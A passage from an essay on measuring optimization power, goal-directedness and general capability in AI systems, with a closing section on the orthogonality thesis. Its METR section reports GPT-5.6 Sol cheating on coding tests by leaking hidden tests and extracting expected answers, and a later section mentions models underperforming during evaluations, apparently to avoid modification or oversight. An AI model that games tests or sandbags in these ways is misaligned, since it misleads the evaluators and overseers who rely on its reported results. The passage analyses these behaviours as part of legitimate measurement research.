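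Yudkowsky adds another condition, that there is no better description that doesn't mention optimization. We don't need to say that a two-headed coin wants to land heads, because we can just say that it always does. The robot's record may not meet this condition either, since "each object is in its place 90% of the time" saves as many bits without saying that the robot wants anything. Describing the robot's goal becomes useful when someone moves the furniture or hides the sock in another room. He expects goals to give the better explanation when we can disturb a system in ways that make its next steps hard to predict but not its final result.

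The condition depends on the observer. Yudkowsky accepts that a sufficiently powerful mind might predict people as we predict the moving parts of a machine, without using their goals. This is awkward if the inferred goal is supposed to determine how much power a person has, because a person's capability doesn't depend on an observer's computing power. He also grants, in a reply to a reader, that for a single problem, a message that names the goal may be no shorter than one that names the output. His formula can score a single result once we have an ordering, but we usually need a series of results to infer the ordering.

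### Three accounts of the same robot

To infer what an agent wants from what it does, we need some idea of how good it is at getting what it wants, which is what we hoped to measure. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model an agent as a reward function and a planner that turns any reward function into a policy. They show that every reward function fits every policy if we choose the right planner. More observation doesn't help, because this holds even if we know exactly what the agent would do in every state.

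They then ask whether a preference for simple descriptions would pick out the right pair. The tidying robot shows why it might not. Each of these descriptions fits everything it does:

| What the robot wants | How it plans | Optimization power of a tidy room |
|---|---|---|
| A tidy room | It does the best it can | 3 bits |
| An untidy room | It does the worst it can | 0 bits |
| Nothing | It follows a fixed routine | 0 bits |

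The second description is about as short as the first, because we can get it by reversing both the reward and the planner. The third may be the shortest, because it only has to describe the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the descriptions people find reasonable, with human wants and biases, are more complex than degenerate ones like the third. Their argument is partly informal. It also assumes a reasonable programming language, since a language could be specially designed to make the right description the shortest.

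They conclude that we need "normative assumptions", which observation can't supply. One that helps a lot in measuring power is that the agent does better than chance at getting what it wants. This rules out the second description. The assumption seems harmless for most machines, but if a robot is trying to tidy with its controls wired backwards, we would wrongly conclude that it wants to make a mess and is good at it.

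### Systems that return to a target

Another approach is to disturb a system and see where it ends up. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way.

One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of two by improving a guess step by step. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it continues from the new number and still arrives at 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone changed a variable mid-run. Similarly, builders working on a house will put back a wall that someone removes overnight. A satellite isn't an optimizing system under this definition, because if we nudge it into a new orbit, it doesn't tend to return to the old one.

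Flint's definition excludes the rock on the beach. If we move the rock a metre, it stays where we put it, so its original place was not a target. The definition also excludes the string of coin flips, because nothing turns a coin back after we turn it over by hand. It also avoids a problem Demski raised against Yudkowsky, that we have to find the agent before we can measure it. Flint looks at the robot and the room together, so nobody has to say which part is doing the optimizing. He argues that no single part of a growing tree does the optimizing.

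Flint uses this to answer two puzzles from the researcher Daniel Filan. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, which would be unlikely without the cap, so a measure based on improbability might call the cap an optimizer. Flint's answer is that it isn't one, because the cap does nothing to bring back a drop that gets out. Filan also asked whether a man's liver optimizes his bank balance, since he would earn far less without it. Flint replies that the man and the economy together form an optimizing system, and that singling out the liver makes no more sense than asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting.

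The standard counterexample is a ball in a valley, which rolls to the bottom wherever we put it, even if we push it on the way. Our rock qualifies too if it lies at the bottom of a pit, since it falls back when someone throws it up. Flint accepts the ball as a weak case of optimization. A robot that wanted the ball at the bottom could also lift it over a barrier, so the system with the robot withstands more kinds of disturbance. *Defining optimization*, an undated essay, also accepts that such simple systems are optimizers and regards agents as the more interesting class. This position is consistent, but it implies that a reliable target isn't enough to show that a system has a goal in the ordinary sense.

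The definition also leaves some choice of target. A robot that reliably tidies the whole room also reliably puts the book away, so "the book is in its place" is a target too, but it scores 1 bit instead of 3. We could require the target to be the smallest set the system reliably reaches. But if the robot always parks on its charger when it could have stopped in any of 16 equally likely spots, the smallest set includes only cases where it is parked there, and the score rises to 7 bits. Someone still has to decide whether parking there is part of the goal.

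We also have to choose a time period. Every closed system eventually runs down into disorder, so Flint suggests either a time limit or an outside source of energy.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns the idea of predictive gain into a computable measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). The measure follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

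Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end with equal probability. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. To calculate its MEG for wanting cheese, we take these steps:

1. Choose a utility function, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. For each possible level of success, find the most random policy that achieves it. This is the maximum entropy part, and it avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond how well it does. In this case, there is one such policy for each chance of going towards the cheese.
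3. Pick the policy that best predicts the mouse, which is the one that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time.
4. Take the average logarithm of the probabilities that this policy gives to the mouse's actual moves, and subtract the same average for random guessing.

With natural logarithms, the mouse scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19, or about 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, or 1 bit, and one that moves at random scores zero. For several decisions, we add up the gains:

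MEG(π) = maximum over π′ of the average, under π, of Σ [log π′(action) − log(1/number of actions)]

Here π is the policy we observe, and π′ ranges over the policies from step 2. We can see the connection with Yudkowsky's answer in the tidying robot example. If the robot's utility is the number of objects in place, its MEG is the 16 bits saved over ten evenings, before we subtract the bits needed to describe the goal.

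Rescaling the utility function, adding a constant to it or reversing it doesn't change the score. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because assuming that it wants cheese but is perfectly bad at getting it predicts its behaviour just as well. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed description again. MacDermott and colleagues mention the option of giving negative scores to policies that do worse than chance, but keep the unsigned version for simplicity.

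If we don't know the utility function, we take the highest MEG over a family of candidates. When the family includes every utility function that depends only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, rescaling leaves three to try: wanting it, avoiding it and not caring. The choice of family is essential because every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if we include utility functions over the mouse's own movements. We can then suppose that the mouse likes making exactly the movements it makes. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by using variables other than the mouse's actions, such as where it ends up. For the same reason, they say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very informative.

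### Testing the measure on a cliff

MEG was tested in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in one top corner and the goal square is in the other, with cliff squares between them. The agent earns 10 points for being in the goal square, loses 10 for being on a cliff square, and loses 1 for being anywhere else. Wind pushes it an extra square towards the cliff 30% of the time.

In one experiment they made the goal easier by extending it to two, three or four squares, and measured a policy that was optimal for each version. In the other, they mixed random moves into the agent's policy. They calculated MEG for the environment's actual reward and for a family of utility functions over squares, represented by a small neural network:

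| Policy | MEG for the actual reward | Highest MEG found in the family |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, 1 goal square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, 2 goal squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, 3 goal squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, 4 goal squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| 10% random moves | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 50% random moves | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% random moves | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Random moves reduce both scores nearly to zero, as they should. Enlarging the goal mostly reduces the score for the actual reward, although the score rises slightly when the goal grows from three squares to four. MacDermott and colleagues explain that more policies reach an easier goal, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to.

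The score for the family stays high because the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts that policy better. The procedure therefore attributes a narrower goal to the agent than the one its policy was optimal for. A narrower goal is harder to hit by chance, so using it to calculate optimization power would give too many bits.

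In the top row, the family's score of 34.3 is also lower than the actual reward's 37.8. If the family can represent the actual reward, its best candidate should score at least 37.8. The search adjusts a neural network step by step and may miss the best candidate, so MacDermott and colleagues treat its result only as a lower bound.

An optimal policy has a MEG score of 37.8, while one with 10% random moves scores 2.4 for the same reward. This is probably because the policies MEG uses for prediction make serious mistakes much less often than minor ones, while an agent that sometimes moves at random is as likely to step off a cliff as to take a harmless detour. The score therefore depends on an assumption about how agents make mistakes, as well as on the family of goals. Tests of language models often avoid inferring a goal by fixing one in advance, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation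 of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) and *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) do.

### The case against an objective measure

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, by Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard, argues that no such measure can be objective. Some of its examples are variations on the mouse example. If there is no cheese, or a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, every policy is optimal and we can't distinguish wandering from pursuing the goal. These cases aren't very damaging, because MEG is zero whenever a system can't affect the utility function, and Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that such problems would be easy to fix.

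Their argument about how precisely to describe a goal is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat, and it may want it now or be willing to wait. Adding a condition to a goal gives a different goal, which may fit all the same behaviour but can change the amount of power. Suppose our robot always has the room tidy by six o'clock. If chance would tidy the room one time in eight, and by six in half of those cases, the robot scores 3 bits if its goal is a tidy room and 4 if its goal is a tidy room by six.

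We could delay the robot one afternoon and see whether it carries on after six. Experiments like this can distinguish any two goals that predict different behaviour in a situation we can set up. MacDermott and colleagues also suggest that changing a system's circumstances might distinguish true goals from ones that only happened to fit. But a goal that predicts different behaviour only in situations we never create will always fit as well as the one we settle on.

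Rajcic and Søgaard also object that MEG treats everything around the agent as having no aims of its own. If two mice are after the same cheese and one walks away, the other has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. What each mouse does depends on what it believes about the other, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable.

Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether a goal can be inferred from a system's internals instead of its behaviour. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard take this as a sign that networks don't store goals in any standard form, since many different sets of weights can do the same job. The experiment is a weak basis for a general conclusion, because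 it used only very simple networks and two made-up tasks, and they acknowledge that the classifiers might be at fault.

Rajcic and Søgaard think a measure like MEG shows how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system alone. *The Veto Variable* (2026) accepts much of this but draws a more favourable conclusion. It argues that using MEG makes the interpretation explicit, because it involves stating which goals are candidates. But it grants that a high score doesn't show that a particular candidate is the agent's own goal. Rajcic and Søgaard are also open to using such measures as practical tools if people state the assumptions clearly.

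How well a model fits a system still depends partly on the system. Once we have chosen the utility function and the set of possible actions, a mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 whoever does the calculation. The measurer chooses the candidates, and we can calculate how much that choice can change the score.

### The price of a long list

Suppose a measurer may choose among N orderings after seeing the result. On any one ordering, a random result has a probability of at most 2⁻ᵏ of scoring k bits or more, so the probability of its doing so on at least one of the N is at most N × 2⁻ᵏ. To correct for the choice, we should subtract log₂ N bits from the best score. With a separate ordering for each of the 2³⁰ strings of coin flips, the correction is 30 bits, which reduces the score to zero. With eight candidate arrangements of the room, the correction is 3 bits, so a single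 tidy evening scores zero and ten in a row score 27 bits.

If there are infinitely many candidate goals, we can't assign the same number of bits to all of them, so some must get fewer than others. Yudkowsky's answer assigns bits by the length of each goal's description, which depends on the language, just as Legg and Hutter's weights depend on the reference machine. Someone who designed a language after seeing the coin flips could give that string a one-bit name and claim a net saving of nearly 30 bits. Fixing the language before seeing the flips prevents this. Two people who fix different languages may still disagree about how many bits a goal takes to describe, but that difference stays the same size while the number of bits saved by an accurate goal grows with every observation.

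Inference therefore replaces a known goal with a list of candidate goals, an initial weight for each and an assumption about how agents make mistakes. This is a much weaker requirement than Yudkowsky's original one, and enough observation can make the initial weights unimportant. But observation can't correct a list that leaves out the right variables. If every candidate concerns the book, the cup and the sock, a robot whose goal concerns only the lamp may score zero, however skilfully it controls the light.

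## Whether real AI systems keep the same ranking when the task changes

The weights affected the ranking of the two mail sorters only because each was better at a different kind of address. Such reversals are possible in theory, so we need evidence about how often real systems change rank between tasks. If they rarely do, a single scale of capability is useful in practice, even if it might fail for a new task or system.

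Most of the evidence comes from language models, because researchers have tested hundreds of them on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with fixed marking rules. The research organisation Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, two benchmarks with this correlation order two randomly chosen models differently about 23% of the time. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for those in different categories.

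### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single number. A simple average of scores wouldn't work, because few models have taken all the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the index. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible combinations. They assume that

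score(m, b) = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the capability of model m, D is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The paper estimates a capability of 1.60 for the original GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 would score 23% and GPT-5 would score 88%.

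A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. This lets us compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models connect their tests. The scores don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. We could add a constant to every capability and difficulty, or double them all and halve the slopes, and the predictions would stay the same. Utility functions also have an arbitrary zero point and unit. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

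With positive slopes, the formula predicts that a more capable model scores higher on every benchmark, so the ranking of models never changes. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a model. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula's predictions account for an average of 81% of the variation in real scores. Some of the errors follow a pattern. Several Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while several Gemini models do the opposite.

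Epoch AI also has to choose the benchmarks for the index. It describes a version with 41, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports seven additions in July 2026. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy for the best models. It warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI score despite being very capable in its own field.

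The index also depends on how people divide the tasks. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight, although the questions are the same. Heitzig and Potham's measure has a similar problem when tea in the red cup and tea in the blue cup count as separate goals.

The order of the models is more reliable than the distances between them. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the distances between scores also come from modelling assumptions. It argues that all such measures track something related, but not identical, to capability.

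### How much one component explains

Factor analysis and principal component analysis look for patterns in a table of scores without assuming that one number is enough. The first principal component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. The second captures as much as possible of what remains. If every pair of k benchmarks had the same positive correlation r, the first component's share of the variance would be

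(1 + (k − 1) × r)/k

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 12 benchmarks and 96 model configurations, each a model at a particular effort setting. The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. For this correlation, the formula gives 81%, close to the 79.4% Zhu found. The second component was smaller than we would expect from random data of the same size.

Other recent analyses also find one large component. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, used five well-known benchmarks, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used ten. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) analysed models' responses across several benchmarks, and *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) used 950 metrics. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used the data behind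 the ECI.

| Analysis | Size | Variance explained by the largest component or factor | Evidence of others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 models | 90% | Second has 7%, too small to retain |
| *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* | 14 models | 80% | Second has 5%, not a separate capability |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 79% | None above chance level |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models | 75% | None retained |
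| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | – | Almost 70% | Up to three components in total exceed chance level |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores | About 50% | Second is borderline |

These percentages aren't directly comparable, partly because they depend on the number of benchmarks. The first component would account for about 20% of the variance across five unrelated benchmarks, but only about 8% across twelve. The studies also use different methods. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that principal component analysis treats all variation, even measurement error, as shared between benchmarks, whereas factor analysis allows for errors specific to each benchmark. The general result isn't new. Krakauer cites a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac that found a common factor accounting for about 66% of the variance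 among 591 models. In human intelligence tests, the first component typically accounts for 40–60%.

Models can still change places when the first component is large. By the same bell-curve calculation as before, an average rank correlation of 0.79 implies that two randomly chosen models swap places between two benchmarks about a fifth of the time.

### New models and old ones

Part of the agreement comes from comparing new models with much older ones. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart rank in much the same order on almost any benchmark. Including both GPT-2 and a model from 2025 therefore raises the correlation, but it doesn't help someone choose between two models from the same month.

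Zhu found that release date accounts for about half of the variation in the main factor. Adjusting the scores for release date reduced that factor's share of the variance that benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty range for this drop includes zero. In Krakauer's data, a similar adjustment reduced the first component's share of total variance from 90% to 77%. The common factor is therefore more than a time trend, but it is a weaker guide to differences between models of the same age.

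Krakauer suggests that the factor is also weakening as models specialise. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. The later group contains only four models, so more data is needed to establish whether there is a trend.

The analyses agree less about what the second component represents. In Krakauer's data, it separates school arithmetic and coding from competition maths and advanced science. Epoch AI's second component runs from strong performance on agentic work, such as carrying out tasks on a computer, to strong performance on vision and advanced maths. The five models at the agentic end are all versions of Claude, so the essay calls the component "Claudiness". It attributes the pattern to the priorities of Claude's developer, Anthropic.

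A component can be too weak to stand out statistically and still contain useful information. Zhu tried to predict models' scores on benchmarks of professional work and multi-step tool use, holding out one benchmark at a time. A simple average of a model's scores on the other eleven accounted for 77% of the variance, and a three-factor description accounted for 81%. The three-factor description had no advantage with prediction methods based on decision trees, but those methods were less accurate for these benchmarks anyway. One number therefore captures most of the information useful for this kind of prediction, but probably not all of it.

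### Agreement among goals that people chose

Epoch AI's essay gives two possible explanations for the common factor. In the "deep" case, one underlying ability helps with tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at all of them. In the "contingent" case, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on all of them at once. Both would produce similar benchmark scores. The essay takes Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent case, since Anthropic's work on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced maths.

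The two explanations predict different results when we extend the ranking to a new goal. If one ability explains the scores, the best models should also do well at tasks nobody has trained them for. If developers' priorities explain the scores, the ranking should hold only for the kinds of tasks developers work on, and the scale would depend on goals that customers and companies chose before anyone calculated an average.

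Epoch AI suggests testing this with an unusual benchmark that hasn't leaked into the training data, but outsiders can't see what a model trained on, so it is hard for them to know what it would find unusual. *CogBattery* (2026) offers some evidence from cognitive tasks given to language models, with human results for comparison. Across 54 models, the first component explained only 39% of the variance, and the analysis retained two dimensions. However, the second was only modestly above chance, and an analysis of a smaller set of 12 results found just one dimension.

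Multilingual tests can also show large reversals. *DEPART* (2026) separates differences between models that hold across benchmarks from differences that vary by benchmark. In one of its two groups of data, a model's overall advantage or disadvantage was typically about 6 percentage points, and its further advantage or disadvantage on a particular benchmark was about 12. If both follow bell curves, the better overall of two randomly chosen models has only about a 64% chance of scoring higher on a particular benchmark.

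All these tests reward things that somebody wanted, such as correct answers or working code. It is easy to invent a goal that reverses the ranking. If we mark a multiple-choice maths test by counting wrong answers, without telling the models, those that are best at maths will come last. If we tell them the new rule and they follow it, the same models will probably come first again, because avoiding every right answer requires knowing which answers are right. A common factor therefore supports a single scale for the kinds of tasks in the sample, provided that the models are trying to do what the tester rewards.

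### GPT-5.6 Sol and three ways to count cheating

A *score* measures what a system did under a particular marking rule, whereas an *ability* is something the system can do when it tries. This difference became a practical problem for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test included over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

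GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests. METR defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

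The time horizon depends heavily on what we do with these runs:

| Runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Discarding the cheating runs left it with no data for several informative long tasks, so the interval in the middle row extends to more than five years of full-time work. The figure in the bottom row is far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

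The rule for marking cheating can greatly change a model's measured time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate is 50%. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solving four properly, cheating on three and failing three. Its success rate is 4/10 if cheating counts as failure, 4/7 if we discard those runs, and 7/10 if cheating counts as success. These tasks are therefore longer than the model's time horizon under the first rule, but shorter under the other two.

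Whether cheating counts as failure or success also affects how GPT-5.6 Sol compares with other models. Transformer notes that the 11.3-hour estimate, which counts cheating as failure, puts it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Counting cheating as success makes the estimate at least 24 times as long. The model's behaviour is the same in both cases, but the ranking of outcomes changes, because an exploit that passes the tests ranks with failure in the first case and with an honest solution in the second.

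METR's standard rule is suitable for measuring how often we would get the work we asked for. It is less suitable for measuring what the model can do, because a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting the exploit as a success doesn't measure this ability either, since finding a bug in a test is a different skill from writing the requested program. METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can also affect how often models cheat, so a change of wording could change the time horizon without changing the model's abilities.

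METR still judged, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. OpenAI had to review and approve METR's post under a non-disclosure agreement, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

### Abilities that models don't fully use

Cheating can make a score too high as a measure of the intended skill. A score can also be too low because the model puts little effort into the task. Tom Everitt, Cristina Gârbacea and colleagues investigated this in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

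GD = (actual result − random result)/(result with full use of abilities − random result)

A model scores 1 if it uses its abilities fully and 0 if it does no better than random choices. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, by contrast, doesn't distinguish a system that can't reach the goal from one that doesn't try.

In one of the tasks, the model has to choose two blocks that make the tallest possible tower. It isn't given their heights, but it can measure each block any number of times. Each measurement has a typical error of 10% of the block's height, and averaging four measurements halves that error. For example, if the blocks are 6, 8 and 10 cm high, the best tower is 18 cm, and choosing two blocks at random gives 16 cm on average.

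Suppose two models both build towers that average 17.2 cm. In a separate test, the first model estimates heights accurately enough that its towers should average 17.8 cm, while the second is less accurate and should manage only 17.2 cm. The first then has a goal-directedness of 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67, because it is failing to use some of its ability, and the second has a goal-directedness of 1.

Everitt and colleagues got their predictions by testing each part of a task separately. For the tower task, they asked a model only to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations in which they added errors of this kind to the true heights and chose the two blocks that appeared tallest. The simulated results were what they would expect if the model measured as carefully during the main task as in the separate test.

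The other main tasks followed the same principle:

- In the cognitive effort task, the model knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible.
- The planning task also required building the towers, with a 20% chance that any action would be replaced by a random one and a 20% chance of a distracting extract from Wikipedia.
- The combined task was similar, but the model had to measure the blocks first.

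The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They used three, four or five blocks and 30 random starting points for each task. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but did not. Three of its readings were above 10 cm, although no block was taller than that. It then built a suboptimal tower.

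No model appeared to use its abilities fully in the tower task or the combined task, although the shortfalls for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were small enough that they could be due to chance. In the planning task, these two models had very high goal-directedness despite imperfect results, so their mistakes mostly reflected limited ability. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified set of towers, but did no better than the others when they also had to plan. A ranking based only on the planning task would not have shown their advantage at building.

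Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" in one version of the tower task and told it that its answer didn't matter in another. The first message improved its results and the second made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model performed far below the level predicted from its separately measured abilities.

The models ranked roughly the same in goal-directedness on all four tasks, and this ranking had little to do with how capable they were. This suggests that the common factor in benchmark scores may come partly from effort. Models that consistently try harder will tend to score higher on many benchmarks, even if their abilities are no greater. Nobody has shown how much of the factor comes from effort, and the evidence of consistent effort comes from eight older models in one simple environment. Still, a high correlation between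 benchmarks isn't enough to establish whether the scores reflect a shared ability or a willingness to do what testers ask.

Everitt and colleagues measured only how well models pursued the goal in the prompt. Developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short or finish quickly, which would conflict with measuring a block many times. A model that stops early may therefore be pursuing a different goal effectively, so its poor tower doesn't show that it is bad at measuring.

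The method also assumes that models make a full effort on the small tests that establish their abilities. This is plausible when models merely struggle to sustain effort through a longer task, but not when they have a reason to appear weak. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* cites research in which models underperformed during evaluations, arguably to avoid modification or oversight. A model that held back equally on the small tests and the full task would score close to 1 on goal-directedness and look like a less capable model doing its best.

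## What follows for the claim that intelligence and goals vary independently

A model that holds back on a test scores low because of its goals, even though its abilities are unchanged. The orthogonality thesis depends on distinguishing abilities from goals. In Bostrom's words, "intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". On this view, a brilliant agent and a much less intelligent one could both have counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay as their only goal.

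Intelligence in Bostrom's sense, "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning", is narrower than what some philosophers mean by rationality. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures unless they fall on a Tuesday. The man would rather suffer agony on a Tuesday than the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit considers this preference irrational. Bostrom doesn't have to decide whether it is, because the man could still be very good at planning, for instance at scheduling painful procedures for Tuesdays.

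Bostrom's claim is about which agents are possible, and he notes that it may still be hard in practice to give a superintelligent agent a particular goal. He also expects a few exceptions to the independence of intelligence and goals. An agent needs enough memory to hold a complex goal, and it may count as having a goal only if the goal guides its decisions, which takes processing power. An intelligent agent that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

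### The argument from measurement

Someone who thinks that optimization power exists only relative to a goal can object to the thesis without considering any actual mind:

1. An agent's capability is its success by some preference ordering.
2. Its level of capability is therefore undefined until someone fixes a goal.
3. "Any level with any goal" therefore doesn't pair two independent quantities.

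A defender of the thesis could reject premise 1 by using a measure that doesn't presuppose a goal. But empowerment measures an agent's situation, not its skill, and Choi's intelligence density can't distinguish multiplying two numbers from writing them side by side without a standard of correctness. Premise 1 also fits Bostrom's definition of intelligence quite well, since means-ends reasoning requires an end.

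A defender of the independence claim is better off accepting the first two premises and rejecting the step to the third, while the critic accepts all three. They disagree about whose goal we have to specify. A measure can take a goal as an input without making an agent's skill depend on the agent's own goal. For example, we need a target to score an archer, but moving the target doesn't change how good a shot she is.

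We can write S(m, g) for the success of an agent with machinery m when it pursues goal g. S has no value until we specify both m and g, as premise 2 requires. But m and g can still vary independently, just as a rectangle's length and width can, even though we need both to calculate its area. The critic is right that S alone can't be the intelligence axis on Bostrom's graph, because S changes with the goal and the axis has to represent something about m.

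Two of the tidying robots, the precise robot A and the clumsier robot B, illustrate this. If we treat the eight possible instructions as goals, pairing each robot with each goal gives sixteen possible agents. Robot A succeeds 72.9% of the time and robot B 21.6%, whatever the goal. In this small world, either level of skill can be combined with any goal, although we can't calculate either success rate without naming a target.

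### Changing the goal and keeping the machinery

To separate m from g in a given agent, we need to be able to change one without the other. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes retargetable agents as those with a defined operation for swapping their utility function, or more concretely as algorithms with a "slot" for it. If an agent isn't very clever and keeps missing ways to get more utility that we can easily see, we may doubt that it is trying to maximise that utility at all. A slot addresses this doubt because we can point to the part of the program that contains the goal.

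The test is then to replace the agent's goal, leave the rest of the agent unchanged, measure how well it achieves the new goal, and repeat with other goals. The resulting list of scores is a property of the agent apart from its original goal, so two agents that differ only in their original goals must have the same list.

Armstrong considers the thesis "trivially true" for an AI built around an explicit utility function, because its designers could substitute any other function. In *General purpose intelligence* he therefore concentrates on harder cases, such as people, neural networks and evolved programs, which have no explicit function to replace. He argues, for example, that a person with a gun to their head will put great effort into almost anything the gunman wants, and that the gun doesn't change the person's intelligence. Arbital's similar argument uses a reward instead of a threat.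 If an alien credibly offered us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we made, we would have no special intellectual difficulty working out how to make a lot of them.

In these examples, people pursue a new goal only as a means to staying alive or getting rich, which remain their final goals. The examples are good evidence that skill carries over to new goals, but weaker evidence that an agent could want paperclips for their own sake. Armstrong tries to address this weakness by putting the gunman and the victim into one AI. A simple subroutine measures progress towards some goal, and punishes or erases the rest of the program if there isn't enough. The whole system then works towards that goal. However, the threatened part would have a reason to disable the subroutine if it could, so this design is less stable than one that pursues the goal for its own sake.

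Armstrong's argument from oracles avoids this problem. An oracle is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. We could attach one to a human-level AI with goal G, which would ask what each possible decision would lead to and then choose the best one for G. Together they would make a superintelligent agent with goal G. Anyone who denies the thesis would have to claim that oracles can't be built, even though any superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of its own actions. The argument is strong because predicting outcomes doesn't require preferring any of them. It works best for goals that the human-level AI can recognise in the oracle's answers. If the goal is very complicated, that AI might choose badly or not know what to ask.

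An agent doesn't have to pass the swap test for the thesis to be true. Suppose a robot has spent a year learning where socks tend to roll. If we then give it a goal about lamps, it will probably do worse at first, because some of what it has learned is useful only for socks. But Bostrom claims only that some agent with the same level of intelligence could have the lamp goal, and a robot that had spent the year learning about lamps might be one.

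### Two identical agents with different goals

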